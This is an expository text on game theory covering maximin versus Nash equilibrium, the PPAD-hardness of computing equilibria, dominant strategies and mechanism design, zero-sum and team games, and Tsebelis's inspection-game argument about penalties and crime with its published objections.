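Rasmusen nevertheless thinks that an equilibrium of this kind may be the best prediction when nothing distinguishes the players. In his version of the game of Chicken, two teenagers drive at each other, and each can swerve or continue. Each gets −3 if neither swerves and 1 if both do. If only one swerves, he gets 0 and the other gets 2. In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other continues, but it is hard to see how they would agree on who swerves, even if they talked beforehand. In the mixed equilibrium, each continues with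 probability 1/4, so they crash one time in sixteen, and each earns 3/4 on average.

### Equilibrium play need not be safe

A player who can't tell which equilibrium the others have in mind might prefer a strategy that doesn't depend on guessing. The security level is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do, and a strategy that guarantees it is called a maximin strategy. No equilibrium pays a player less than this, because the player could otherwise gain by switching to the maximin strategy. The equilibrium payoff, however, is only what the player gets if the others play their part. In two-player zero-sum games the minimax theorem removes this gap. The following general-sum game shows how wide it can be:

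| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both players mix half and half, and each earns 3 on average. But the row player's equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee 3, because it earns 4 if the column player chooses left and only 2 if the column player chooses right. To guarantee 3, the row player has to choose top with probability 3/4, which earns 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 against left and 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3 against right. The column player can also guarantee 3, by choosing left with probability 1/4.

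So the row player can guarantee 3 by playing maximin, while the equilibrium strategy yields 3 only if the column player also does what the equilibrium requires. The added risk has no apparent benefit. Harsanyi usually defended equilibrium, but Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) report in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that he considered maximin the rational choice in such games. He called them "unprofitable" because their equilibria give the players no more than mutual maximin does. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler also leaned towards maximin in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), a paper mostly about zero-sum games. Aumann was more emphatic in 1985, writing that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

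Harsanyi argued for equilibrium on the ground that it is self-enforcing. Players who expect it have no reason to depart from it, so they don't need to trust each other. Maximin lacks this property. If the column player chooses left with probability 1/4, the row player's best response is to choose top every time, which earns 3.5. If the row player chooses top with probability 3/4, the column player's best response is to choose left every time, which earns 4.5. Advising both players to use maximin would therefore be what Selten called a self-destroying prophecy, because a player who expected the other to follow the advice would do better to ignore it.

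Both arguments are sound, but they address different needs. Maximin suits a player who has no reliable expectation about the other player. Equilibrium describes expectations that two players could hold about each other and both be right. *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* (Eilon, 1973) also treats maximin and equilibrium as distinct solutions and makes the choice between them depend on the players' objectives. The owner of the machine doesn't have to choose between them, because the machine's probabilities don't depend on anyone's expectations.

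Maximin can even leave both players better off than equilibrium does. In this example, each player can be cautious, bold or spiteful:

| | Cautious | Bold | Spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6, 6 | 4, 8 | 4, 2 |
| Bold | 8, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Spiteful | 2, 4 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

Being spiteful is always worse for a player than being cautious, so no one does it in equilibrium. Once both players rule it out, being bold is always better than being cautious, so in the only equilibrium both are bold and earn 5 each. But a bold player would get 0 against a spiteful one, while a cautious player always gets at least 4. Two maximin players are therefore both cautious and earn 6 each. They do better than in equilibrium because both guard against a choice no sensible opponent would make, so their higher payoff is a poor argument for maximin as a rule of reasoning.

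People who reason their way to equilibrium are not always better off than people who play safe. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that, as long as both players have at least two actions and one of them has at least three, there are games in which both players do better when both play maximin than they do in any equilibrium. This remains true after any small change in the payoffs, so such games are not rare coincidences.

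### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, finds an optimal policy in a Markov decision process in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. It also finds a maximin strategy in a two-player game. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players, and there is strong evidence that none exists.

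Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but that label doesn't fit the problem of finding an equilibrium. As Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems, PPAD, largely to describe cases like this, where a solution is certain to exist but hard to find.

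The basic problem in PPAD is called End of the Line. It concerns an enormous collection of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program computes the neighbours of any point, but if the points have labels of 100 binary digits, there are about 10^30 of them. One given point has an arrow out and none in. The line that starts there can't go on for ever or run back into itself, so it must end at another point. The task is to find that end, or an end of any other line. Following the arrows will find one, but it may take too long to be practical. PPAD contains every problem that can be translated efficiently into this one.

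Finding an equilibrium belongs to the class PPAD because of how one proves that an equilibrium exists. Shoham and Leyton-Brown derive Brouwer's theorem by dividing a triangle, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, into small cells and walking from cell to cell through "doors" of a certain kind. No cell has more than two such doors, so the walk can't branch, and some walk from the boundary must end in a cell close to a fixed point. These walks are the kind of lines described in the End of the Line problem.

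A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding approximate Brouwer fixed points. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, recount how Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players, and how others soon extended the result to three. Many people expected the two-player case to be easier, but Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that it is also PPAD-complete. The proof, as Roughgarden (2018) describes it in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, constructs a game in which every equilibrium simulates, gate by gate, the circuits that define an End of the Line problem, so finding an equilibrium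 also finds the end of a line. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) shows that the problem remains hard even for two-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1 and the 1s are very sparse.

Players might settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no one can gain more than some small amount ε by changing strategy, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proved that, for some fixed ε, finding even an approximate equilibrium takes about n^(log n) steps when each player has n actions, assuming that End of the Line requires nearly exponential time. This number of steps grows faster than any polynomial. Polynomial-time methods do exist for larger errors, and *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered the best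 error they can guarantee for two players from 1/3 to about 0.31. With an error that large, a player could still gain almost a third of the full payoff range by changing strategy.

With more players, the guarantees are much weaker. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that, under Rubinstein's assumption, for any fixed error below 1 there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time method can always find an equilibrium within that error. They convert a hard two-player game into one with many players, where the average payoff is close to 0 whatever the players do. Unless the players' strategies encode an approximate equilibrium of the original game, every player could earn nearly 1 by changing strategy. A method that found even a very rough equilibrium of the large game would therefore also find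 an approximate equilibrium of the two-player game.

Rubinstein's assumption about End of the Line remains unproved. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude reported algorithms fast enough to refute a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a standard problem in logic. Deng and colleagues point out that the reported savings do not directly contradict Rubinstein's assumption, which already allows for savings of that size. OpenAI has also announced a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) explains this as the conjecture that it is PPAD-hard to find values that even approximately satisfy nearly all of a circuit's gates. If the conjecture holds, it is PPAD-hard in games with many players to find a profile in which nearly all players are close to a best response, even if each player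 has two actions and interacts directly with only three others.

Choosing a particular equilibrium can be harder than finding any. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that pays the players at least a given amount is NP-hard, which makes payoff dominance hard to apply to large games. Mathematicians also assign most equilibria an index of +1 or −1. In the film game, the two equilibria in which the couple go together have index +1 and the mixed one has −1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) shows that finding an equilibrium with index +1 is complete for PPADS, a class of problems at least as hard as PPAD, in which one must find the finishing end of a line rather than another starting point. Listing and comparing all the equilibria is also impractical for large games, because *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) constructs two-player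 games with enormous numbers of them.

All these results concern the worst case. Small games are easy to solve, and many large ones have a structure that makes them easier. But economists often assume that people in a market or a contest will be in equilibrium, and people who can't compute an equilibrium need some other way to reach it. Aaronson argues that anyone who thinks the existence of equilibria matters to debates about free markets should take the difficulty of finding them just as seriously.

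## When does one player's optimal strategy survive?

In some games, a player can choose well without computing an equilibrium. In the simplest of these, one of the player's strategies is a best response whatever the others do.

### Dominant strategies

*Partially Observable Multiagent Reasoning*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes two strangers on a game show who will never meet again. Each can take $100 for herself or give $1,000 to the other. With payoffs in dollars, the game is:

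| | Take | Give |
|---|---|---|
| Take | 100, 100 | 1100, 0 |
| Give | 0, 1100 | 1000, 1000 |

Taking leaves a player $100 better off than giving, whatever the other player does. Taking is therefore a dominant strategy, and she can choose it without knowing what the stranger will do. But if both take, each gets only $100 instead of the $1,000 each would get if both gave, because each player who takes gains $100 and costs the other $1,000.

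The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that the equilibrium is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal, meaning that another outcome would be better for someone and worse for no one. Neither player has made a mistake, since giving would have made her $100 poorer. A lone decision maker's optimal strategy attains the highest expected payoff available. Each player in this game also has an optimal strategy, but when both follow it, each ends up with $900 less than if both had given.

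Taking is no longer dominant if the same two people play repeatedly. Against someone who always takes, a player should take from the start. Against someone who plays tit-for-tat, giving in the first round and then copying her previous move, giving every time is worth 10,000 with a discount factor of 0.9. Taking once and then giving is worth 9,200, and taking every time is worth 2,000. So she should open by giving to the tit-for-tat player and by taking from the other, but she has to make her first move before she knows which of them she faces.

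Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that dominant strategies are rare in games that arise naturally. More often, a player can only rule out some strategies. In the market with two growers, where the price is 12 minus the total number of crates, bringing more than 6 crates never earns more than bringing 6. If the first grower trusts the second not to exceed 6, he can rule out bringing fewer than 3. If the second expects this, he can rule out bringing more than 4.5, and the first can then rule out bringing fewer than 3.75. Repeating these steps leaves only the equilibrium of 4 crates each. But each step needs a further assumption about how the other grower reasons, so 4 is not a dominant strategy. If the other grower brings 6 crates, for example, bringing 3 earns more than bringing 4.

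### Two-player zero-sum games

A player without a dominant strategy may still have one that is optimal in a weaker sense. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses a penalty kick in football, with these probabilities of a goal:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Kicker shoots right | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The kicker and the keeper face each other, and left and right are from each player's own point of view, so they go to the same side of the goal when one goes left and the other goes right. The kicker wants a high probability of a goal, and the keeper wants a low one. The kicker should shoot left if the keeper dives left and right if the keeper dives right, so neither direction is dominant for the kicker.

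Suppose the kicker shoots left with probability p. He then scores with probability

- 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.3p if the keeper dives left;
- 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.7p if the keeper dives right.

Raising p increases one of these and reduces the other, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. They are equal at p = 0.6, where both are 0.48. A kicker who shoots left with probability 0.6 therefore scores with probability 0.48 whatever the keeper does, even if the keeper knows these odds. Without randomising, the most he could guarantee is 0.3, by always shooting right.

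The keeper can make the same calculation. If he dives left with probability 0.7, the kicker scores with probability 0.48 from either side. So the kicker can guarantee 0.48, and the keeper can prevent him from getting more. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that the two numbers always match in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

max over s₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂) = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂).

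The left side is the first player's security level, and the right side is the lowest expected payoff to which the second player can hold him. Their common value is the value of the game. The theorem requires mixed strategies. If neither player could randomise, the kicker could guarantee only 0.3, and the keeper could at best hold him to 0.6, by diving left.

Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem before Nash defined equilibrium, but Shoham and Leyton-Brown derive it from the existence of an equilibrium. Let v be the first player's payoff in any equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. His strategy is a best response to the second player's, so he can't get more than v against her strategy and therefore can't guarantee more. Her strategy is also a best response to his. Because the game is zero-sum, her best response minimizes his payoff, so his equilibrium strategy guarantees him v. His security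 level is therefore v, and the same argument works for her. *Equilibrium Points in n Person Games*, Nash's 1950 note, observes that the minimax theorem and the existence of an equilibrium are equivalent for these games.

The theorem also solves the problem the couple had when each took a film from a different equilibrium. Suppose a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, and the players take their strategies from different ones. The first player's strategy guarantees him at least v, and the second player's strategy prevents him from getting more. He therefore gets exactly v, and neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the new pair is also an equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, named this property interchangeability and called a game solvable if its equilibria have it. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can use any equilibrium strategy without knowing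 which equilibrium the opponent's strategy comes from.

This is much closer to the lone decision maker's optimum than equilibrium generally is, but the kicker's mixture, like Holmes's, is not the best reply to every opponent. Against a keeper who always dives left, the mixture still scores with probability 0.48, while always shooting left scores with probability 0.6. A kicker who is sure of the keeper's habit should shoot left, but if he is wrong and the keeper dives right, his chance of scoring falls to 0.2.

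### Why a third player breaks the result

With three players, requiring the payoffs to add to zero rules out almost nothing. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that any game becomes zero-sum if we add a dummy player who has no influence and whose payoff is the negative of the others' total. In the film game, for example, the dummy would lose 3 whenever the couple went together. The couple would still have three equilibria and no way to tell which one to play.

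The proof fails because an opponent's best choice for herself need not be the worst one for the first player. Cai, Candogan and colleagues show the consequences in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* with a game of pennies. Suppose Anna always shows heads, while Ben and Clara choose which side to show. Ben pays Anna 1 if their pennies match, and she pays him 1 if they don't. Clara pays Ben 1 if their pennies match, and he pays her 1 if they don't.

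Clara can guarantee 0 by tossing her coin, and she can't guarantee more. But if she tosses it, Ben should always show tails, because that wins a penny from Anna and costs him nothing on average against Clara. Clara would then do better by always showing heads. So the strategy with the best guarantee is not part of any equilibrium.

In every equilibrium of this game, Clara shows heads. Ben then gets 0 whichever side he shows. If he always shows tails, Clara wins 1 and Anna loses 1. If he tosses his coin, everyone gets 0 on average. Both are equilibria, so Clara's payoff depends on a choice that doesn't affect Ben's own payoff, and the game has no single value for her.

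Cai and colleagues study games like this one, in which each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from separate two-player games, and all players' payoffs always add up to zero. Linear programming can find an equilibrium in these games, so they are easier to solve than most three-player games. But a player's payoff can differ from one equilibrium to another, and combining strategies from different equilibria need not produce an equilibrium.

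Nash and Shapley, in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, found similar effects in a more realistic setting. Each player pays an ante, receives a high or a low card, and can bet a fixed amount or pass. When the ante equals the bet, the game has one equilibrium, in which the player who acts last gains 0.121 of an ante on average. If the other two cooperated against him, he could guarantee himself an average of only 0.016. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium payoff and the guarantee would be equal. When the ante is about 1.04 times the bet, the game has a range of equilibria in which the second player's choices move money between the other two without changing his own payoff.

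### Players with identical payoffs

When all players have the same payoff in every outcome, they face what economists call a team problem. Because there are finitely many combinations of actions, a best joint plan exists, and no player would gain by leaving it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's "conflicting maximum problems" become a single maximum problem, like Crusoe's, except that several people control the variables.

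This remains true if the members have different information. The plan then has to specify what each member does after each observation they might make. As long as the members agree on the probabilities, some plan is best for all of them.

As in the stag hunt, however, a plan can be an equilibrium without being the best one. In an example of Nash's, both players get 1 if they both choose the first of two actions and 0 otherwise, so both choosing the second is also an equilibrium. To find the best plan, the players have to compare whole plans, not just check whether one player could do better by switching alone.

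When two plans tie for best, the players have the same problem as the two drivers in a country without traffic rules. In another of Nash's examples, both players get 1 if they choose matching actions and −10 if they don't. The equilibria are not interchangeable, so Nash calls the game unsolvable. If both players pick at random with equal probability, each gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5 on average, which is the most either can guarantee.

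The players could settle which plan to use by talking beforehand or relying on a shared habit. But the payoffs alone don't show whether they have such a habit, and this matters for earlier decisions. Suppose the two players can stop and get 0, or go on to this game. Going on is worth 1 if they are sure to coordinate and −4.5 if they choose at random. It is worthwhile only if the chance that they coordinate is above 10/11. Boutilier points out in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* that a later coordination problem makes it hard to assign a value to the situation that leads to it, and so to define an optimal policy. Boutilier therefore includes the players' method of coordinating in the description of the state, so that a situation in which they have already settled on a plan can have a higher value than one in which they have not.

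### Very many small players

One player among a great many may have almost no effect on the total. For example, suppose n growers supply a market where the price per crate is 12 minus the average number of crates per grower, and bringing x crates costs a grower x²/2. A grower who takes the price as given should bring a number of crates equal to the price, because the last crate then costs as much to grow as it earns. If everyone does this, each grower brings 6 crates, the price is 6, and each earns 36 − 18 = 18.

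A grower could do slightly better by bringing fewer crates to raise the price. If there are n growers and the others each bring 6 crates, his best number of crates is 6(n + 1)/(n + 2), which earns him an extra 18/(n(n + 2)). This gain is 2.25 with two growers, 0.15 with ten, 0.0018 with a hundred, and negligible with ten thousand.

His best choice still depends on what the others do, because together they determine the price. If they each brought 8 crates, the price would be close to 4 and he should bring about 4 crates. A large population therefore gives him a fixed environment only once he knows or can predict the price. If all growers share a prediction, it must also come true when they act on it, and here only a prediction of 6 does.

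Mean-field game theory, developed in the 2000s, extends this reasoning to decisions over time. Each player faces a Markov decision process in which rewards and transitions depend on how the whole population is distributed over the states. The player takes the future course of this distribution as given and computes an optimal policy. In a solution, the distribution follows the expected course when everyone uses such a policy. The solution is therefore an equilibrium, but it is easier to work with because nobody has to consider how any particular person will react. There can also be several solutions. If ten thousand drivers all expect the others to keep left, each does best to keep left, and the same is true of keeping right.

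Aumann (1964) argued in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* that one trader's influence is never exactly zero while the number of traders is finite. He therefore modelled a market with a continuum of traders, as many as there are points on a line. A single trader doesn't affect the totals in such a market, just as removing a single point doesn't change the area under a curve. Aumann proved that the outcomes in which everyone takes prices as given are exactly those that no group of traders could improve on by trading only among themselves. In finite markets, other outcomes usually pass this test too. He added that the model doesn't suit a market with a participant as large as General Motors.

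Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, had warned that large numbers alone do not produce these conditions. If large groups act together, the important dealings may be between a few coalitions. Suppose half of the ten thousand growers form a cartel that limits what its members bring, while the rest take the price as given. The cartel does best by having each member bring 4.8 crates, which raises the price to 6.4 and each member's earnings from 18 to 19.2. These figures would be the same with a million growers.

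Aumann's theorem doesn't exclude such a cartel, because it concerns groups that withdraw and trade among themselves, while the cartel profits by selling to everyone else. The cartel is vulnerable because each member could earn 20.48 by bringing 6.4 crates while the others kept to the agreement. Its members are in much the same position as the strangers on the game show. Whether each grower faces a fixed price depends on whether the cartel can enforce the agreement.

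### Rules that create a dominant strategy

Sometimes a person can choose the rules of a game so that players have a dominant strategy. The study of how to do this is called mechanism design. The standard example is the second-price auction, also called the Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

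Bidding exactly what the item is worth to her is a dominant strategy for every bidder. Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) proves this by comparing her value v with the highest of the other bids, p:

- If v is above p, bidding v wins and earns her v − p. Any other bid above p earns the same, because her own bid doesn't affect the price. A bid below p loses the item and earns 0.
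- If v is below p, bidding v loses and earns 0. So does any other bid below p. A bid above p wins, but she pays more than the item is worth to her.
- If v equals p, she earns 0 whether she wins or loses.

No other bid does better in any of these cases, so she doesn't need to know p or estimate what the others will bid. She would need to in an auction where the winner pays her own bid, because her best bid then depends on the highest rival bid. If the item is worth 100 to her, she should bid just above 60 when the highest rival bid is 60, and just above 80 when it is 80.

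Charging the third-highest bid would also make her best bid depend on what the others bid. Suppose the item is worth 100 to her and the others bid 110 and 70. If she bid 115, she would win and pay 70, a gain of 30. But if the others bid 110 and 105, the same bid would win at a price of 105, a loss of 5.

The proof assumes that her own bid has no effect on p. This assumption would fail if a dishonest seller could read the bids and add a false one just below the highest, because bidding more would then mean paying more. Dominance also doesn't protect the auction from agreements among bidders. If the two people who want the item most agree that one of them will stay out, the price falls without either of them misjudging anything.

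When everyone bids truthfully, the item goes to the person who values it most. But in the prisoner's dilemma, dominant strategies leave both players worse off than if they had both cooperated. A designer therefore has to find rules that give everyone a dominant strategy and lead to a good outcome.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a limit on such rules. If a rule selects one of at least three possible outcomes without using chance, and people may rank the outcomes in any order, it can always give everyone a dominant strategy only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person's ranking decides the outcome.

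Suppose a voter in an ordinary three-candidate election prefers C to B and B to A. She should vote for B if the other votes are split evenly between A and B, but for C if they are split evenly between A and C, so no single vote is best in both cases. With only two candidates, voting for the one she prefers is a dominant strategy.

The theorem doesn't apply to the second-price auction, even though the auction has many possible outcomes, because bidders' preferences are restricted. Each bidder cares only about whether she gets the item and what she pays, and prefers to pay less. Other restrictions on preferences can also allow a dominant strategy. Suppose three flatmates have to set a thermostat, and each prefers temperatures closer to a personal ideal. If they each name a temperature and use the middle one, naming the ideal is a dominant strategy. With ideals of 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the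 setting is 20. The flatmate who wants 23 gains nothing by naming 30, and naming anything below 20 would make the room colder. If they used the average instead, that flatmate would have to name 31 to get 23, and the best temperature to name would depend on what the others named.

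## What goes wrong when an opponent is treated as a random event?

Most games have no dominant strategy, so a player has to estimate what the others will do. The simplest method is to give each possible action a probability and maximise expected payoff, as the walker does with rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Crusoe behaves as if he were alone until he finds a footprint in the sand, then starts fortifying his house because he has to reckon with people as well as nature.

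### Rain and police patrols

The political scientist Tsebelis compares someone without an umbrella, who must decide whether to go out when it might rain, with a driver in a hurry, who must decide whether to speed when the police might be patrolling. Both decisions have two acts and two states, so the calculation looks the same. Suppose speeding is worth 5 to the driver, the fine is 6, and she has an even chance of meeting a patrol, which would certainly catch her. Her expected payoff from speeding is 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, so she speeds. If the fine rises to 25, her expected payoff falls to 5 − 0.5 × 25 = −7.5, so she keeps to the limit. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker founded the economic theory of crime on calculations like this one, which imply that higher penalties reduce crime.

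This conclusion assumes that the chance of meeting a patrol is still one half after the fine goes up. But unlike the chance of rain, that chance depends on what drivers do. If drivers stop speeding, patrols catch nobody, and the police have better uses for their officers. Once they cut back patrols, speeding becomes worthwhile again.

Tsebelis adds that information about the weather differs in value from information about police patrols. A forecaster who learns more about tomorrow's weather can publish it, and every reader benefits. A police force that published tonight's patrol routes would help drivers speed elsewhere. The police therefore have a reason to keep their patrols unpredictable, whereas the weather is unpredictable only because people don't know enough about it.

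### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe it with four numbers: the gain from the crime g, the punishment p, the cost of an inspection k, and the inspector's reward for catching an offender r. The offender's payoff comes first in each cell:

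| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Commit the crime | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| Obey the law | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

The punishment is larger than the gain (p > g), and the reward is larger than the cost of inspecting (r > k). As in matching pennies, in every cell one of the two players would want to change their choice.

The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, and each player's probabilities must make the other indifferent between their two actions. Let s be the probability of a crime and c the probability of an inspection.

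- Inspecting earns sr − k on average, and not inspecting earns 0. These are equal when s = k/r.
- Committing the crime earns g − cp on average, and obeying earns 0. These are equal when c = g/p.

The punishment p appears in the inspection rate but not in the crime rate. If g = 5, k = 5 and r = 10, the crime rate is 50% for any punishment above 5. Raising the punishment from 6 to 25 lowers the inspection rate from 83% to 20%.

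Tsebelis shows that the same holds for rewarding good behaviour. Welfare programmes that make a law-abiding life more attractive leave the crime rate unchanged and reduce policing. To lower the crime rate in this model, a government has to change the inspector's payoffs, by making inspections cheaper or successful ones more rewarding. For example, if the inspection cost k falls from 5 to 2, the crime rate falls from 50% to 20%.

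He applies the argument to regulated firms, employees and countries under economic sanctions. Scholars mostly agreed that sanctions don't work, but governments were using them more and more. In his account, a sanction smaller than the gain from misbehaving has no effect. If the sanction is already larger than the gain, making it more severe changes only how often governments have to impose it.

He also suggests that a manager should raise rewards and penalties to save on monitoring. Whether this benefits her depends on what r stands for. If r is the real value of catching an offender, she gains nothing, because fewer inspections mean fewer catches, and the expected payoff from inspecting is zero in equilibrium at every level of p. If r is a bonus that she pays the inspectors, she does save money.

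### Savage's independence assumption

Tsebelis uses Leonard Savage's axioms for expected payoff to explain why decision theory suits rain but not the police. He takes one axiom, the "sure-thing principle", to require that the states of the world don't depend on the decision maker's act. Rain meets this requirement, but he argues that the police don't, because they enforce the law if people break it and relax if people obey. He puts the probability of enforcement at one if there is a violation and at zero if there is none.

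But in the game he then solves, both sides choose at the same time, so the driver's decision to speed can't affect whether a patrol is on her road. In the equilibrium the two sides also randomise independently, so she meets a patrol with probability g/p whether or not she speeds. Tsebelis's probabilities of one and zero describe what the police would do if they knew her choice, but in this game they act without knowing it.

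Tsebelis compares the police to the demon in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a demon predicts whether someone will take one box or two and fills the boxes accordingly. The comparison would work if the police could predict each driver's choice and send a car in response, but ordinary police forces respond only to how often people in general break the law.

A driver who estimates the chance of a patrol and maximises her expected payoff is therefore making no mistake. The equilibrium depends on that calculation, since g/p is the patrol rate at which her expected payoff from speeding is zero. The mistake is to treat the probability as constant when whatever produced it is changing. A legislator makes this mistake by observing a patrol rate of one half, raising the fine and assuming that the rate will stay the same, even though the police chose that rate in response to the old fine.

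This criticism is narrower than Tsebelis's, but it still applies to much policy analysis. It also fits his account of what happens when the penalty goes up. He expects people to commit fewer crimes in the short run. The police then notice and cut back on enforcement, and crime rises to its old level.

### Objections to the result

The claim that penalties don't affect crime drew replies at once. In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), Bianco and Ordeshook debated with Tsebelis whether a game played once by two players is an adequate model.

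William Bianco argued that the police and the public meet again and again, so the model should be a repeated game. A police force might then keep patrolling after speeding has stopped, because drivers would start speeding again if it relaxed. *Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) studies a workplace version, in which an employee works or shirks and an employer decides whether to inspect. Their combined payoff is highest when the employee works and the employer doesn't inspect. This can't be an equilibrium in a single round, because an employee who is sure of not being inspected will shirk. In a repeated game, an employer who can reward or punish the employee after each round has more ways to achieve this outcome.

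Peter Ordeshook objected that the game needs more than two players. A third party can matter because the crime rate k/r stays constant only if a higher penalty doesn't change the inspector's payoffs. If a city council gives the fines to the police department, for example, a higher fine raises r as well as p, and the crime rate falls.

Ordeshook also accused Tsebelis of technical errors, and at least one of the 1989 paper's general claims, that a two-player game with no equilibrium in pure strategies has exactly one mixed equilibrium, is false. As a counterexample, suppose two players each enter one of two rooms. If they choose the same room, they play matching pennies there, and the winner gets 3 and the loser 1. If they choose different rooms, both get 0. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because a loser would turn her penny over and a player alone in a room would join the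 other. But both players entering the left room and tossing their pennies is a mixed equilibrium, and so is both entering the right room and tossing them. Tsebelis used the claim to extend his result to criminals who can choose among many kinds of crime, so that extension needs a different argument.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, raised two further objections. The result fails if the policy maker moves first. Even when both sides move at the same time, it holds only if the available choices are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough.

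A large enough increase in a fine can reduce speeding. If speeding is worth 5 to drivers and the fine is 4, they speed even when they are certain to be caught. Raising the fine to 6 cuts the speeding rate from 100% to 50%, but further increases have no effect on it.

The result can disappear when players choose from a continuous range. Suppose a driver chooses how far to exceed the limit, x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the police choose a patrol rate y between 0 and 1. Speeding is worth x − x²/2 to the driver, and her expected fine is Fxy, where F measures how severe the fines are. The police get xy − y²/2. Her best response is x = 1 − Fy (or 0 if this is negative), and theirs is y = x. In equilibrium both x and y equal 1/(1 + F). When F rises from 1 to 3, the excess speed and the patrol rate both fall from 1/2 to 1/4. Neither side has to be indifferent between its options, because each can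 adjust a little at a time, so drivers respond to higher fines by speeding less.

The order of moves matters too. Suppose each driver who speeds costs the police 5, whether or not they catch her, in addition to the payoffs in the inspection game with g = 5, k = 5 and r = 10. If both sides choose at the same time, half the drivers still speed at any fine above 5. But now let the police announce a patrol rate and stick to it:

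| Fine | Police payoff if the rate is just high enough to stop speeding | Police payoff if the rate is just too low to stop it | What the police choose | Drivers who speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4.2 | −0.8 | The lower rate | All |
| 25 | −1.0 | −4.0 | The higher rate | None |

With a fine of 6, the police would have to patrol more than five sixths of the time to stop speeding, so they do better by letting everyone speed and collecting the rewards for catching them. With a fine of 25, they need to patrol only slightly more than a fifth of the time, which makes deterrence worthwhile for them, so speeding stops.

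Tsebelis claimed in 1989 that his result also holds when the players move in sequence. He reasoned that if the police chose a patrol rate above g/p, the public would stop breaking the law and the police would then want to patrol less. But police who can still change their rate haven't moved first. The claim also fails when the potential offender moves first and the other side sees its move, as Tsebelis assumed for economic sanctions. A country won't misbehave if it knows it will face sanctions that cost more than it stands to gain.

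In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) considers a single inspector who plans far ahead and faces a population of short-sighted, imperfectly rational would-be criminals. These criminals react to the inspector without trying to anticipate him, so he can plan around their reactions, much as the wife could exploit a husband who copied her last choice of film. His task is therefore a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time.

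Tsebelis defended his conclusion in several papers. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) presents one model in which neither the police nor the public fully know the other's payoffs and another in which both have many strategies. In both models, changing the penalty affects the police's behavior but not the crime rate. The result therefore doesn't depend on the simplest two-by-two game, but the models don't establish it for games with a different structure, such as those in which the police can commit themselves. In *Crime and Punishment*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) argued that Tsebelis's general criticism of decision theory had survived the replies, but that his result about payoffs holds only in some games, depending on how the players' choices are linked. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt the payoffs of the inspection game from empirical studies of crime and found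 that the severity of punishment may affect offending.

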